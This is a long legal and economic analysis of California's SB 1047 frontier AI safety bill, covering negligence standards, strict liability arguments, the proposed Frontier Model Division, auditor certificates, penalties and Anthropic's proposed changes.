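California's general negligence rule, section 1714 of the Civil Code, makes an exception to the extent that victims brought the injury on themselves. A person who sues has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and that the defendant's carelessness caused the injury.

How this old rule applied to AI was less clear than Wiener's side tended to suggest. A California Legislature analysis of a 2025 bill, AB 316, explained that defendants can sometimes avoid liability when an independent cause produced the harm, and that they might describe an AI system's own decisions as such a cause. AB 316, which became law later that year, rules out this defence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that Chamber of Progress and TechNet, two trade groups that had also opposed SB 1047, objected that AB 316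 would increase liability. Legislators would have had little reason to pass the bill, and the trade groups little reason to fight it, if everyone had agreed that existing law already held developers responsible.

SB 1047 gave courts four things to consider when deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it had implemented and followed the protocol;
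- whether the protocol, on paper and in practice, was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models;
- how rigorously it had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

The bill called these factors "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could not win just by showing that it had followed its own plan, and it would not automatically lose because a competitor had a better one. American courts have long treated industry custom this way. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio would have warned them about. The court held the owners responsible even though few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, because an entire industry can be careless.

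The comparison with other developers would have been hard to apply to frontier AI because there were only a handful of firms to compare. One unusually cautious firm could have raised the standard for all of them, or they could all have settled on an undemanding one. The first two factors also conflicted slightly. An ambitious protocol would have scored well for quality, but it would have given the developer more commitments that it might fail to meet. A lawyer might therefore have advised a client to write a decent but less ambitious plan that it was certain to follow.

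In April the Senate committee's staff had worried that the bill used "reasonable" so often that it would be hard to interpret. They asked for "concrete benchmarks and standards" to guide developers and help prosecutors. The four factors helped somewhat, but they only listed topics to consider at trial, so a developer still could not know in advance what would count as reasonable care.

### The Hand formula

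Negligence law does not require every imaginable precaution, so it also has to consider what a precaution costs. The California Legislature's staff wrote in another analysis of AB 316 that firms have a reason to invest in safety beforehand if they may have to pay for careless design, testing or deployment. The best-known account of how much they should invest comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Under Hand's formula, a defendant is careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Juries do not usually hear the formula, but lawyers and economists use it to explain what "reasonable" means.

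Suppose that three more months of testing would cost a developer $12 million. The tests would reduce the chance of a cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage from 3% to 1%. Two percent of $1 billion is $20 million, so the tests prevent more harm on average than they cost, and it would be careless to skip them. The answer depends on the estimated probabilities, though, and experts could easily disagree about them:

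| Estimated reduction in the chance of the attack | Average harm prevented | Careless to skip the tests? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | $100 million | Yes |
| 2 percentage points | $20 million | Yes |
| 1 percentage point | $10 million | No |
| 0.02 percentage points | $200,000 | No |

The tests are worth buying if they reduce the probability of the attack by at least 1.2 percentage points. For car brakes, accident records can support an estimate that precise, but no such records exist for catastrophes that have never happened. Larger harms require even more precise estimates. If the attack would do $100 billion of damage, the tests are worth buying if they reduce its probability by at least one in about 8,300. An expert who puts the reduction at one in 5,000 would call the developer careless and an expert who puts it at one in 50,000 would not, but neither could show a jury much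 data.

The formula is therefore least useful for the disasters that SB 1047 was meant to prevent. This helps explain why the bill's four factors were mostly about procedure. A court can more easily find out whether a company ran the tests it said it would run than establish the probability of an engineered pandemic. But a company judged this way could keep excellent records and still release a dangerous model.

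### When liability is enough

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell asked when the threat of a negligence suit is enough to make firms careful and when the state should set rules beforehand. His answer depended on whether the firm or the state knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

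The best argument for liability is Shavell's point that when firms understand their products better than officials do, detailed rules will require some useless precautions and miss some valuable ones. AI developers certainly knew more about their models than the state of California did, which supports letting them design their own safeguards, as the bill did. But Shavell's argument works best when firms know how large their risks are, and the leading laboratories did not know how likely their models were to cause a catastrophe.

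Liability looks much worse when judged by whether companies could pay for the harm they cause. Imagine a company worth $2 billion whose model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The average harm is $100 million, but the company cannot lose more than it has, so its own average loss is only $20 million. It would refuse to spend $50 million on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would be worth twice that to society. Google's parent company could pay for a $10 billion disaster, but a startup that had just spent its investors' money on training could not, and no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic.

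SB 1047 dealt with one part of this problem. If affiliated companies had "purposely and unreasonably" arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability, and this would obstruct the recovery of damages, the bill required courts to hold them all responsible. This would have stopped a rich parent company from avoiding liability by putting its riskiest model in a subsidiary with no money, but it would have done nothing about a developer that was too small to pay.

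Shavell's third consideration was whether the responsible firm would face a suit. Victims may not know who injured them, particularly if the harm is spread thinly or takes years to appear. People would almost certainly notice a catastrophe, but investigators might be unable to tell which model had written the code for a cyberattack, especially if the attacker had used a private copy of an open model. The bill required developers to take reasonable care to make a model's actions traceable, which helped because a liability rule has little effect if nobody can identify the defendant.

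Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation, because courts get involved only when something goes wrong, while regulated firms have to comply every year. This difference mattered less for SB 1047 because it covered so few developers, each spending more than $100 million on a single training run.

Shavell concluded that liability and regulation often work best together. By his tests, SB 1047 was right not to rely on lawsuits after a disaster, because the developer might be bankrupt by then. They also support the bill's choice to leave the engineering to developers. They give less support to its omission of an insurance requirement, which would have been the most direct way to ensure that somebody could pay.

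### Weil's case for strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, called the bill's rules reasonable but thought they were too lenient on developers. His main argument was that nobody knows how to make frontier AI safe, so a developer could adopt every recognised precaution and still cause a disaster. The Attorney General would then have to prove that the developer's safety plan had been inadequate, which Weil expected to be "extraordinarily difficult" if nobody had thought of a better plan at the time. He was writing in May about the "reasonable assurance" wording, and his objection is stronger against reasonable care, which openly excuses a developer that did what a sensible competitor would have done.

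Weil wanted developers to be strictly liable, however careful they had been. American law already treats some abnormally dangerous activities this way, including blasting and crop dusting. To qualify, an activity must be uncommon and create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Weil argued that training a model above the bill's compute threshold met both conditions, though he expected courts to hesitate to call any kind of software development abnormally dangerous.

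Strict liability avoids much of the difficulty with Hand's formula because a jury doesn't have to decide whether three more months of testing would have reduced the risk by one percentage point or by two. The developer makes that estimate itself, using everything it knows, and pays if the estimate turns out to be wrong. The developer also has a reason to look for precautions that no one has invented yet, whereas under negligence it is usually enough to keep up with the best existing practice.

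But strict liability does not help when the developer cannot pay, so Weil made two further proposals. The first was compulsory insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A reckless developer would then have to persuade an insurer before going ahead. The second was punitive damages, beyond what the victims lost, when a model caused a small harm that could easily have been a huge one. Suppose a model does $5 million of damage in a failed attack, and the evidence shows that releasing it carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100 billion disaster, far more than the developer or its insurer could pay. The average cost of that risk was $100 million, which no court could have collected after the disaster. Weil would have a court take it into account in the smaller case, while the developer is still solvent.

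The final bill let the Attorney General seek punitive damages, but only under California's ordinary rule, section 3294 of the Civil Code, which requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. A developer that took a very large risk in good faith would usually have avoided punitive damages, though this was the kind of developer Weil most wanted to deter.

The main objection to strict liability is that it would discourage innovation. Weil replied that it only makes developers pay for the harm they do, so a model that does more good than harm should still be profitable. This overlooks that a developer earns only part of the value its model creates. If a scientist uses the model to find a new drug, for example, the developer isn't paid for every life the drug saves. A developer that has to pay for all of the harm but earns only some of the benefit may abandon models that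 would have been worth having. How much this matters depends on how likely one thinks disasters are, which people in the SB 1047 debate disagreed about more than anything else.

### Whether the bill created new liability

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), or a16z, had invested in nearly 100 AI companies and objected to the bill for the opposite reason. Wiener had written to the firm on 1 July, arguing among other things that developers could already be liable under existing law. The firm replied on 2 August that "SB 1047 creates new civil liability".

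a16z's legal argument rested on the economic loss rule. Under that rule, someone who has lost only money, with no injury or property damage, generally cannot sue for negligence over a matter that a contract covers. Its letter cited *Sheen v. Wells Fargo Bank* (2022), in which the California Supreme Court refused to let a homeowner sue a bank for carelessly handling his requests to modify his loans. a16z reasoned that most people use software under a contract with its developer, so existing law exposed developers to few negligence claims. It argued that SB 1047 would add expensive duties, a public enforcer and remedies "well beyond existing tort law".

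This argument does not apply to most of what the bill was about. The economic loss rule does not prevent suits over deaths, injuries or physical damage, so it would not protect a developer whose carelessness contributed to mass casualties. The victims of a chemical weapon would also have no contract with the company whose model helped to make it.

The argument is stronger for cyberattacks. If hackers shut down a power grid, much of the damage might be lost income at shops and factories that suffered no physical harm. California courts often reject negligence claims for such losses even when there is no contract. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that local businesses could not recover income lost when residents moved away. SB 1047 counted $500 million of "damage" from an attack on critical infrastructure as a critical harm, but did not specify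 whether that included lost income. If it did, the Attorney General could have sued over losses that the businesses themselves could not have recovered.

The bill also voided any contract term that waived liability for violating the bill, or that shifted this liability to someone else in exchange for using the developer's products. Software companies often protect themselves with such terms, so a16z had some reason to think the bill would change those companies' legal position.

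Supporters could point out that the bill gave injured people no new right to sue. The Attorney General would enforce the developers' duties, and the only private action in the bill let employees ask a court to stop retaliation for whistleblowing. The bill's duties were "cumulative" with those under other laws and did not limit existing rights or remedies, so victims would have kept any negligence claims they already had. Calvin wrote that the August amendments were not meant to override the ordinary rules of causation.

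But a statute can affect private suits even if it doesn't authorize them. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was negligent if it broke a law, the violation caused the injury, and the law was meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of harm. Someone injured in a catastrophe could therefore have brought an ordinary negligence claim and used a violation of SB 1047 to raise this presumption, which the defendant could then have tried to rebut. The state's unfair competition law might have provided another route. It lets people who have lost money sue over business practices that break other laws, though not for damages.

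Victims would also have had better evidence. In an ordinary negligence case against an AI company, the plaintiff's lawyers have to find out what the company knew and what it promised its own staff. SB 1047 would have given them a published safety plan and a yearly audit report to start from. In its August letter, a16z complained that competitors could obtain confidential material through public records requests. The final text exempted the Attorney General's copies of the protocols and audit reports from those requests.

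a16z was right that the bill created new liability, though the economic loss rule was not the best argument for that claim. The new liability was mainly to the state. A developer that skipped an audit or failed to write a protocol would have broken the law even if nobody was hurt, whereas negligence requires harm. As for private suits, Wiener was largely right that the bill defined an existing duty more clearly. But a clearer duty is also easier to enforce, which would have raised legal costs for a company that had been counting on negligence being hard to prove.

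## The Frontier Model Division and how close it came to licensing

Until August 2024, SB 1047 assigned the review of safety plans to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. In June, the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection tried "to set the record straight" about the bill, writing that it "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI". They were right that the division could not issue licences in any version of the bill. But in the same document they proposed that, from 2028, developers could not use or release a covered model without a certificate from an auditor the division had accredited.

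### The division's powers in the spring

The version that FastDemocracy dates to 16 April gave the division jobs that were mostly administrative or advisory. Developers would send it certifications, signed under penalty of perjury, that they had complied with the law or that a model qualified for the exemption. The division would review the annual certifications and publish a summary of its findings. It would also receive reports of safety incidents, publish them with the names removed, and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. It could charge fees, including one for filing a certification, up to the reasonable cost of its work.

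The division would also host confidential meetings where rival developers could compare safety methods without breaking antitrust law. It would draft model jury instructions and describe the kinds of AI incident that might justify a state of emergency, along with the orders a governor could then give.

The April text required the division to set up an "optional" system for accrediting outside firms for three years at a time. An accredited firm could certify that a developer was following the division's standards. The February draft lacked the word "optional", but it did not require developers to hire an accredited firm either.

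The division's most important power was to issue "guidance, standards, and best practices", which could include more specific requirements under the developer's legal duties. Before training began, developers without an exemption had to implement this guidance, relevant guidance from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the safety practices of developers with comparable models. Read literally, this could have legally required one laboratory to adopt another's practices. The division could also add criteria that every safety and security protocol had to meet and require further information in developers' annual certifications.

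This guidance was compulsory, though guidance is usually advisory. California's administrative law generally bars agencies from enforcing such rules unless they have adopted them as regulations, after public notice and comment. A developer might therefore have challenged a rule the division had simply announced. But if the division had followed the procedure, it could have imposed detailed technical requirements without another vote in the legislature. The spring version of the bill thus made the division a prescriptive regulator, closer to an office that writes a building code than to one that issues building permits.

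The April version had already narrowed this power slightly. The February version required the division to issue guidance "sufficient" to prevent unreasonable risks. The April version changed "sufficient" to "necessary", which gave the division a reason to leave out precautions that were helpful but not essential. It also removed standards recognised by academic and nonprofit experts from the guidance that developers had to implement.

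### What the division could not do

The division had no power to grant or refuse permission to train or release a model. A developer that claimed the exemption before training had to file a certification, but the bill set no waiting period and did not let the division reject the filing. A developer that claimed the exemption after training could file up to 30 days after the model's commercial release. The division could not fine a developer or order it to shut a model down. Only the Attorney General could sue, and a court would decide the case. The division's listed powers did not include inspecting a laboratory or demanding a model for testing.

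The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff summarised the bill as creating "a state entity to oversee the development of these models". That was accurate, but "oversee" can mean anything from reading annual reports to approving each product.

One way to tell a licence from other kinds of regulation is that the firm has to wait until officials act. The April text let developers go ahead even if officials did nothing. Suppose the division had issued guidance requiring an outside laboratory to test every covered model for its ability to help make biological weapons. A developer that skipped the test would have broken the law, and the Attorney General could have sued. But a developer that had arranged the test could have trained and released its model without waiting for state officials to read the results.

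### The licensing proposals of 2023

A year earlier, prominent people had proposed actual licensing. At a US Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, what rules he would write. Altman said he would form a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also proposed safety standards, with tests for dangerous abilities such as self-replication, and audits by independent experts.

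That September, the subcommittee's chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a short framework for a federal AI law. It called for an independent oversight body to license companies that developed advanced general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing its data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants.

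| | Altman, May 2023 | Blumenthal–Hawley, September 2023 | SB 1047, April 2024 | SB 1047, 20 June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a threshold of capability | Advanced general-purpose models and high-risk uses | Those above a compute or performance threshold | Those above compute and cost thresholds |
| Permission needed | Licence from a new federal agency | Licence from an independent oversight body | None | From 2028, a private auditor's certificate before use or release |
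| Who could withdraw it | The agency | The oversight body, if the company failed its conditions | Nobody, as there was no permission to withdraw | Nobody expressly, though each annual certification had to include a certificate |
| Safety rules | Official standards and tests | Conditions attached to the licence | The developer's protocol and compulsory state guidance | The developer's protocol, with state guidance to consider |
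| Outside audits | By independent experts | By the oversight body | Optional accreditation of auditors | Compulsory, by accredited auditors |

SB 1047 includes much of what these proposals contain, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, incident reports and outside auditors. But they were licensing proposals because they required a company to get an official's approval first, and the April text did not. It also covered fewer models than the senators wanted to cover. Their framework gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that should need a licence, while the Assembly committee's staff thought the most advanced models of June 2024 fell well short of California's compute threshold.

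### The June amendments

The Assembly privacy committee approved its amendments on 18 June, and they appeared in the bill's text two days later. They moved the division from the Department of Technology to the Government Operations Agency and gave it new powers to update the compute thresholds by regulation every year from 2027 and to accredit the auditors whom developers now had to use. The committee's staff acknowledged that these changes let the division determine which companies the law covered and "how strictly to enforce compliance".

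The staff wanted adjustable thresholds because they could not predict which models would be dangerous. A model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause a critical harm, or models trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless. Testing harmless models rigorously would make little sense once others a thousand times larger existed. The division's regulations had to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and it could not change the $100 million cost test.

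At the illustrative price used earlier, where 10^26 operations cost $100 million, that last limit meant the division could have reduced the number of newly trained models the bill covered but not increased it. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would have added no newly trained models, because a run of that size would cost only $10 million. Raising it to 10^27 would have exempted training runs costing up to $1 billion.

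But the June text set no minimum cost for fine-tuned models. The division could have lowered the fine-tuning threshold to, say, 10^24 operations, and a company that spent just over $1 million modifying a covered model would have become a developer with the full set of duties. Open-source developers had good reason to worry about this until August, when the $10 million minimum ruled it out.

The committee also took away some of the powers the division had in the spring version of the bill. Its June amendments deleted developers' duty to implement all covered guidance, so they only had to consider what the division issued. The amendments also deleted the division's power to add criteria for protocols and to demand extra information in certifications. Although they gave the division power over who would check whether developers had made their models safe, they removed much of its power to tell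 developers how to do so.

The committee created a five-member Board of Frontier Models to supervise the division. The governor would appoint one member each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, subject to Senate confirmation. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would each appoint one more. The staff hoped a range of perspectives would keep the division's work "fair and free of bias".

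### Whether the auditor's certificate was a licence

The June text would have required developers, from 1 January 2028, to obtain a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using a covered model or making it available for commercial or public use. The division would have set the accreditation standards and decided which firms met them. The committee's staff explained the new requirement in one short paragraph and did not discuss what would happen if an auditor refused to issue a certificate.

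This certificate differed from a licence in several ways. The developer could train its model without the certificate. It could choose its own auditor, and nothing in the amendments stopped it from trying another if the first refused. No state official would rule on a particular model. The auditor was to check whether the developer had met its duties under the bill, a narrower question than whether releasing the model would benefit the public.

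But those duties included the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. To certify compliance with that ban, an auditor would have had to judge the risk, the hardest question in the bill and one the developer had until then been free to answer first. If the auditor and the developer disagreed, the developer could not lawfully release the model. It could look for a more agreeable auditor, but it might not have had many to choose from, since few firms in 2024 had experience testing whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon.

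The certificate requirement also resembled licensing in that official inaction could have blocked a release. If the division had been slow to accredit auditors, nobody could have issued certificates, and developers could not have lawfully released covered models. The amendments covered a similar delay over the compute thresholds by keeping the existing figures in force until the division adopted new ones, but they made no such provision for the certificate.

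Other systems of product approval also rely on private firms. In the European Union, manufacturers of higher-risk medical devices need a certificate from a "notified body", which is often a private company authorised by a national government. The manufacturer chooses and pays the body, but cannot sell the device without the certificate. Few manufacturers would find this requirement much less burdensome because a private company, rather than a government agency, issued the certificate.

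The committee was right to deny that the bill created licensing, if licensing strictly means permission from a public authority. Its denial was also accurate for every requirement that would have applied before 2028. But for models released after that date, "licensing" would have been a more accurate description than the committee staff's denial, because the certificate would have had most of the functions of a licence. A private auditor would have made the decision, and a state office would have chosen who could be an auditor.

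### The certificate becomes an audit

The Assembly Judiciary Committee approved further amendments on 2 July, and the text that FastDemocracy dates to 3 July removed both the certificate and the division's power to accredit auditors. The certificate requirement had been in the printed bill for thirteen days and would not have taken effect for another three and a half years.

A yearly outside audit took its place and stayed in the final bill, though at this stage the audits would have begun in 2028. The division could only issue guidance on good auditing practice.

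Under the June text, an auditor who found a serious violation could keep the model off the market by refusing the certificate. Under the July text, the auditor would describe the violation in a report, and the developer could still release the model unless it posed an unreasonable risk or had some other legal problem. The Attorney General would then decide whether to sue. When Bengio and his co-signatories told state leaders on 7 August that the bill required no agency's permission, the certificate requirement, an indirect form of permission, had been gone for five weeks.

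### What survived the division's removal

The August amendments abolished the division, as Anthropic had asked. According to Calvin, this answered stakeholders who worried about "excessive institutional overhead". He said that the division's three most important responsibilities (updating the compute thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors) had moved to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency whose departments handle matters such as purchasing and information technology.

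| Function | July 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Updating compute thresholds | Division | Government Operations Agency, with the Board's approval |
| Safety guidance for developers | Division | Government Operations Agency, with the Board's approval |
| Standards for auditors | Division, as guidance | Government Operations Agency, as binding rules with the Board's approval |
| Receiving compliance statements and incident reports | Division | Attorney General |
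| Publishing anonymised incident reports | Division | No one |
| Advising the Attorney General on violations | Division | No one |
| Advice on states of emergency | Division | No one |
| Proposed jury instructions | Division | Replaced by four factors in the bill |
| Charging fees | Division | No one |

One of the three surviving powers became stronger. Under the July version, official guidance for auditors would have been optional, but the final text, which FastDemocracy lists as enrolled on 3 September, required the agency to write binding rules for them. The bill required developers to begin hiring auditors in January 2026 but gave the agency until January 2027 to issue its first rules, so the first audits might have followed only the profession's general best practices.

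The agency also gained a little more discretion over the compute thresholds. In June, the thresholds had to cover the models that posed "the greatest risk" of enabling critical harms, while in the final text they had to cover models that posed a "significant risk", which is a larger group if several kinds of model are dangerous. The cost floors still limited which models the agency could cover.

From February, the bill required the division to propose jury instructions based on criteria such as the rigour of a developer's protocol and how it compared with other developers' protocols. The July amendments removed that list, but much of the list returned in August as the four factors for judging reasonable care. This gave the criteria more force, because California's Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, could have declined to adopt the division's instructions.

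Removing the division also made more information public. The bill had previously required developers to send their full protocols and audit reports to the division. Calvin explained that, with no division to receive them, developers would publish redacted versions instead. Public disclosure is more market-friendly than confidential reporting to a regulator, though a company might well have preferred to show its safety plan to a few officials rather than to its competitors. The change also left nobody responsible for publishing anonymised incident reports, so other developers could have missed useful warnings.

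### The enlarged Board

The Board of Frontier Models grew from five members to nine. The governor would still appoint a majority of five: one member each from the open-source community and the AI industry, and one expert each in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Speaker would appoint two academics with AI expertise, and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint two members of its choice.

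The final text only partly protected the Board's independence. Members could not take instructions from anyone, but whoever appointed them could remove them at any time. They also could not have a financial interest in an entity "subject to regulation by the board". The member from the AI industry would therefore have had to come from a company the bill didn't cover, or give up any shares in one it did.

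The Board could not write rules itself, but the agency's regulations and guidance needed its approval before taking effect. This was a substantial power, so it is hard to say that the August amendments left the state with no new regulator. In a 2025 analysis of a later AI bill, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that SB 1047 would have created "a new state agency", meaning the Board.

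### What the division might have cost

The appropriations committees of both houses put SB 1047 on their suspense files, in May and August, according to FastDemocracy. The committees use these files to hold bills with significant costs to the state and compare them before deciding which to pass. The division's fees would have let the state recover its costs from developers, if the legislature agreed to spend the money that way. The final text gave the agency and the Board no power to charge fees, so removing the division also moved the cost of oversight from AI companies towards taxpayers.

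In January 2026, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, estimated that a later proposed measure to create a commission to regulate certain frontier AI companies would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year. Fees, assessments and penalties would cover most of that. The Frontier Model Division might have cost less, since it would have been an office within an existing agency. If it had cost $20 million a year, split equally among five developers, each would have paid $4 million, or at most 4% of what it had spent on computing for a single covered model. That would have been a real expense, but it probably would not have decided whether a company trained a model.

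### How much power the removal took away

By August, the division had lost its most intrusive powers. The June amendments had ended its control over developers' methods, and the July amendments had removed the certificate and the accreditation of auditors. When the division itself was removed in August, most of its remaining authority passed to other officials, and the authority over auditors grew. The removal attracted more attention than the two earlier rounds of amendments but changed legal powers much less.

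The larger loss from removing the division was expertise. It would have had its own income and only one subject, and its staff would have read every developer's certification and told the Attorney General when something looked wrong. Without it, a developer whose model weights were stolen would have had to report the theft within 72 hours to the Attorney General's office, which also handles consumer fraud and criminal appeals. The Attorney General could have hired specialists, but the final text did not require it. Violations would probably have been harder to spot, especially those that only an engineer would notice.

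Developers might have been glad of that, and free-market groups that distrust agencies in general had another reason to welcome the Division's removal. An office that exists only to regulate frontier AI has an interest in finding more of it to regulate, and the Division could have asked later legislatures for the powers it had lost in June and July. The Government Operations Agency had plenty of other work and less reason to ask. It would also have been less able to block a release by accident, because if it had never issued a rule, the original compute thresholds would have stayed in force and developers could have kept releasing models.

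## Penalties, court orders and the August 2024 amendments

In every version of SB 1047, the Attorney General had to go to court before a developer could face a fine or an order. The early drafts allowed fines for any violation and, in some circumstances, orders to delete a model. The August amendments limited most fines to violations that had caused harm or were about to. They also removed an earlier limit on injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it.

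### Penalties in the final text

Under the bill's final text, the Attorney General could seek a civil penalty if a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or if it was "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". A first violation carried a maximum penalty of 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and each later violation carried a maximum of 30%. As in the test for coverage, the bill based this cost on average cloud prices, regardless of what the developer had paid.

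| Computing cost of training | Cap, first violation | Share of a $500 million harm | Cap, each later violation | Share of a $500 million harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | 2% | $30 million | 6% |
| $1 billion | $100 million | 20% | $300 million | 60% |

The first row shows roughly the lowest cap for a newly trained model, since the bill did not cover cheaper models. A company that became a developer by fine-tuning might have had a lower cap. If it spent $30 million on fine-tuning, the cap would be $3 million, provided a court counted only the company's own computing costs and not the original developer's.

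The caps depended on what a developer had spent on training, so they were the same for a $500 million cyberattack as for a pandemic. For a $100 million model, a fine alone would have been a weak deterrent, since a developer that skipped $12 million of safety testing and paid the maximum first penalty would still have been $2 million better off. Damages would have mattered much more. If the Attorney General had recovered the full $500 million, a first penalty would have added at most 2% to that amount for a $100 million model and 20% for a $1 billion model. But legislators left it unclear whose losses the Attorney General could claim. The February draft provided for damages "to persons aggrieved", and the final text dropped those words.

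The penalties mattered more when a violation had done little damage. The harm did not have to come close to a critical harm. If a violation led to a $50,000 property loss, the developer of a $1 billion model could have faced a penalty of up to $100 million, although a judge could have chosen a far smaller sum and the constitutional ban on excessive fines would have applied. If thieves copied a model's weights because the developer had neglected its cybersecurity, the violation had arguably caused a theft of property, and the Attorney General could have sought a penalty before anybody misused the model.

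Calvin wrote that developers could now face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. The same claim appeared in the *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill. This was true of the bill's safety duties but not of its rules on whistleblowers and computing clusters. A developer that punished a whistleblower could have owed the ordinary Labor Code penalty of up to $10,000 per employee, whether or not its model had hurt anyone. An operator of a computing cluster that failed to check its customers could have owed up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations.

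The same clause allowed penalties against auditors, but its drafters seem to have cited the wrong paragraph. They cited the developer's duty to publish the audit report instead of the next paragraph, which banned auditors from knowingly making misrepresentations. The mistake probably would not have protected a dishonest auditor from penalties, because the clause separately covered auditors who broke the rules intentionally or recklessly.

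### Injunctions before harm

The final text did not make injunctions conditional on harm. The Attorney General could therefore have asked a court to enforce any duty in the bill, including duties that would rarely lead to a fine. A developer that refused to hire an auditor would probably not have hurt anyone, but a court could have ordered it to hire one, and a company that disobeys a court order can be in contempt. The Future of Life Institute gave more serious examples, in which a court could tell a developer to fix "an egregious vulnerability" or to reduce an unreasonable risk before continuing to distribute its model commercially.

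Calvin said the August wording was simpler and brought the bill closer to existing California law, under which a court grants an injunction only against a wrongful act that threatens irreparable injury. He called this bar "high but reachable when truly necessary".

The standard for getting a preliminary injunction may have been lower for a state official. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a county sought a preliminary injunction to stop a company from violating an ordinance that specifically provided for injunctions. The California Supreme Court held that once a government body in this position shows it will probably win, judges should presume that the potential harm to the public outweighs the potential harm to the defendant. To rebut the presumption, the defendant must first show that the injunction would cause it grave or irreparable harm. SB 1047 also provided for injunctions,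 so the Attorney General would have had a good argument for the same presumption.

Under the February and April drafts, a court could grant an injunction only in response to harm or an imminent risk to public safety. Wiener's assurance in May that the Attorney General would have to prove an imminent threat before stopping a release matched that wording, but the final text no longer contained it. In effect, the August amendments removed the condition from injunctions and added a similar one to fines. This may not have benefited a developer with a finished model to sell, because if a court blocked the release of a $1 billion model for six months, the lost sales could easily have exceeded the maximum fine for a first violation.

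### What the earlier drafts allowed

| | 7 February | 16 April | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney General's role | Must sue on reasonable cause | May sue | May sue |
| Fines | Up to 10%, then 30%, of development cost excluding labour | No change | Up to 10%, then 30%, of computing cost |
| Harm needed for a fine | No | No | Harm or imminent risk |
| Order to delete the model | After harm or imminent risk | No change | Not named |
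| Order for full shutdown | Named, with no condition about harm | No change | Not named |
| Other injunctions | After harm or imminent risk | No change | No condition about harm |
| Statements under penalty of perjury | Claim to the exemption | Claim to the exemption and yearly compliance | None |

The penalty percentages stayed the same from the first draft to the last, but the spring versions allowed penalties even if a violation caused no harm. Those versions gave a developer ten business days to send the Frontier Model Division a modified safety protocol. A developer that had spent $100 million on its model and missed the deadline could in theory have owed $10 million. A court probably would not have imposed that penalty, but a company's lawyers would have had to tell the company about it.

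Deletion was the most drastic order in the California Legislature's February draft, because it would have permanently destroyed a model that had cost its developer tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The draft allowed deletion only after harm or when a risk was imminent. A separate paragraph listed orders for a full shutdown without this condition, perhaps by oversight. By June, the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection were describing both orders as subject to the condition.

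The August amendments removed the bill's references to both orders. This took out an alarming phrase but may not have changed what a judge could do, since the final text still allowed injunctions and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate".

The bill's perjury provisions were expanded before they were removed. Under the February text, a developer that claimed the exemption for harmless models had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. The April text applied the same penalty to the yearly certificate of compliance, which a senior executive had to sign. CalChamber had already objected that developers faced "potentially criminal liability" over an assessment that required a level of certainty "impracticable if not impossible to obtain".

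Perjury in California means wilfully stating something one knows to be false, so an executive who sincerely misjudged a model would not have committed it. But the word helped opponents claim that the bill would send developers to jail. The August amendments replaced the certificates with "statements of compliance", which did not mention perjury. Calvin pointed out that existing law on giving false documents to a public agency would still apply to these statements.

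### Anthropic's proposal

The most detailed plan for a lighter bill came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and was one of the few companies that expected the bill to cover them. In a letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) declined to support SB 1047 as written but promised its support if the legislature made all the changes it listed. Unlike many critics, Anthropic accepted the bill's premise. It thought AI systems would probably be capable of catastrophic harm in the near future, and that private companies lacked adequate incentives to prevent it.

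Anthropic's quarrel was with pre-harm enforcement, meaning legal action against a developer before any damage has occurred. It proposed to replace most of this with deterrence:

- A developer of a model costing more than $100 million would have to write and publish a safety plan, but the state would not decide what went into it.
- Before any harm, the state could act if the developer failed to publish or follow its plan, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe.
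- If a catastrophe did happen, and the plan had fallen short of best practice in a way that materially contributed, the developer would share liability for it, even if somebody else had misused the model.

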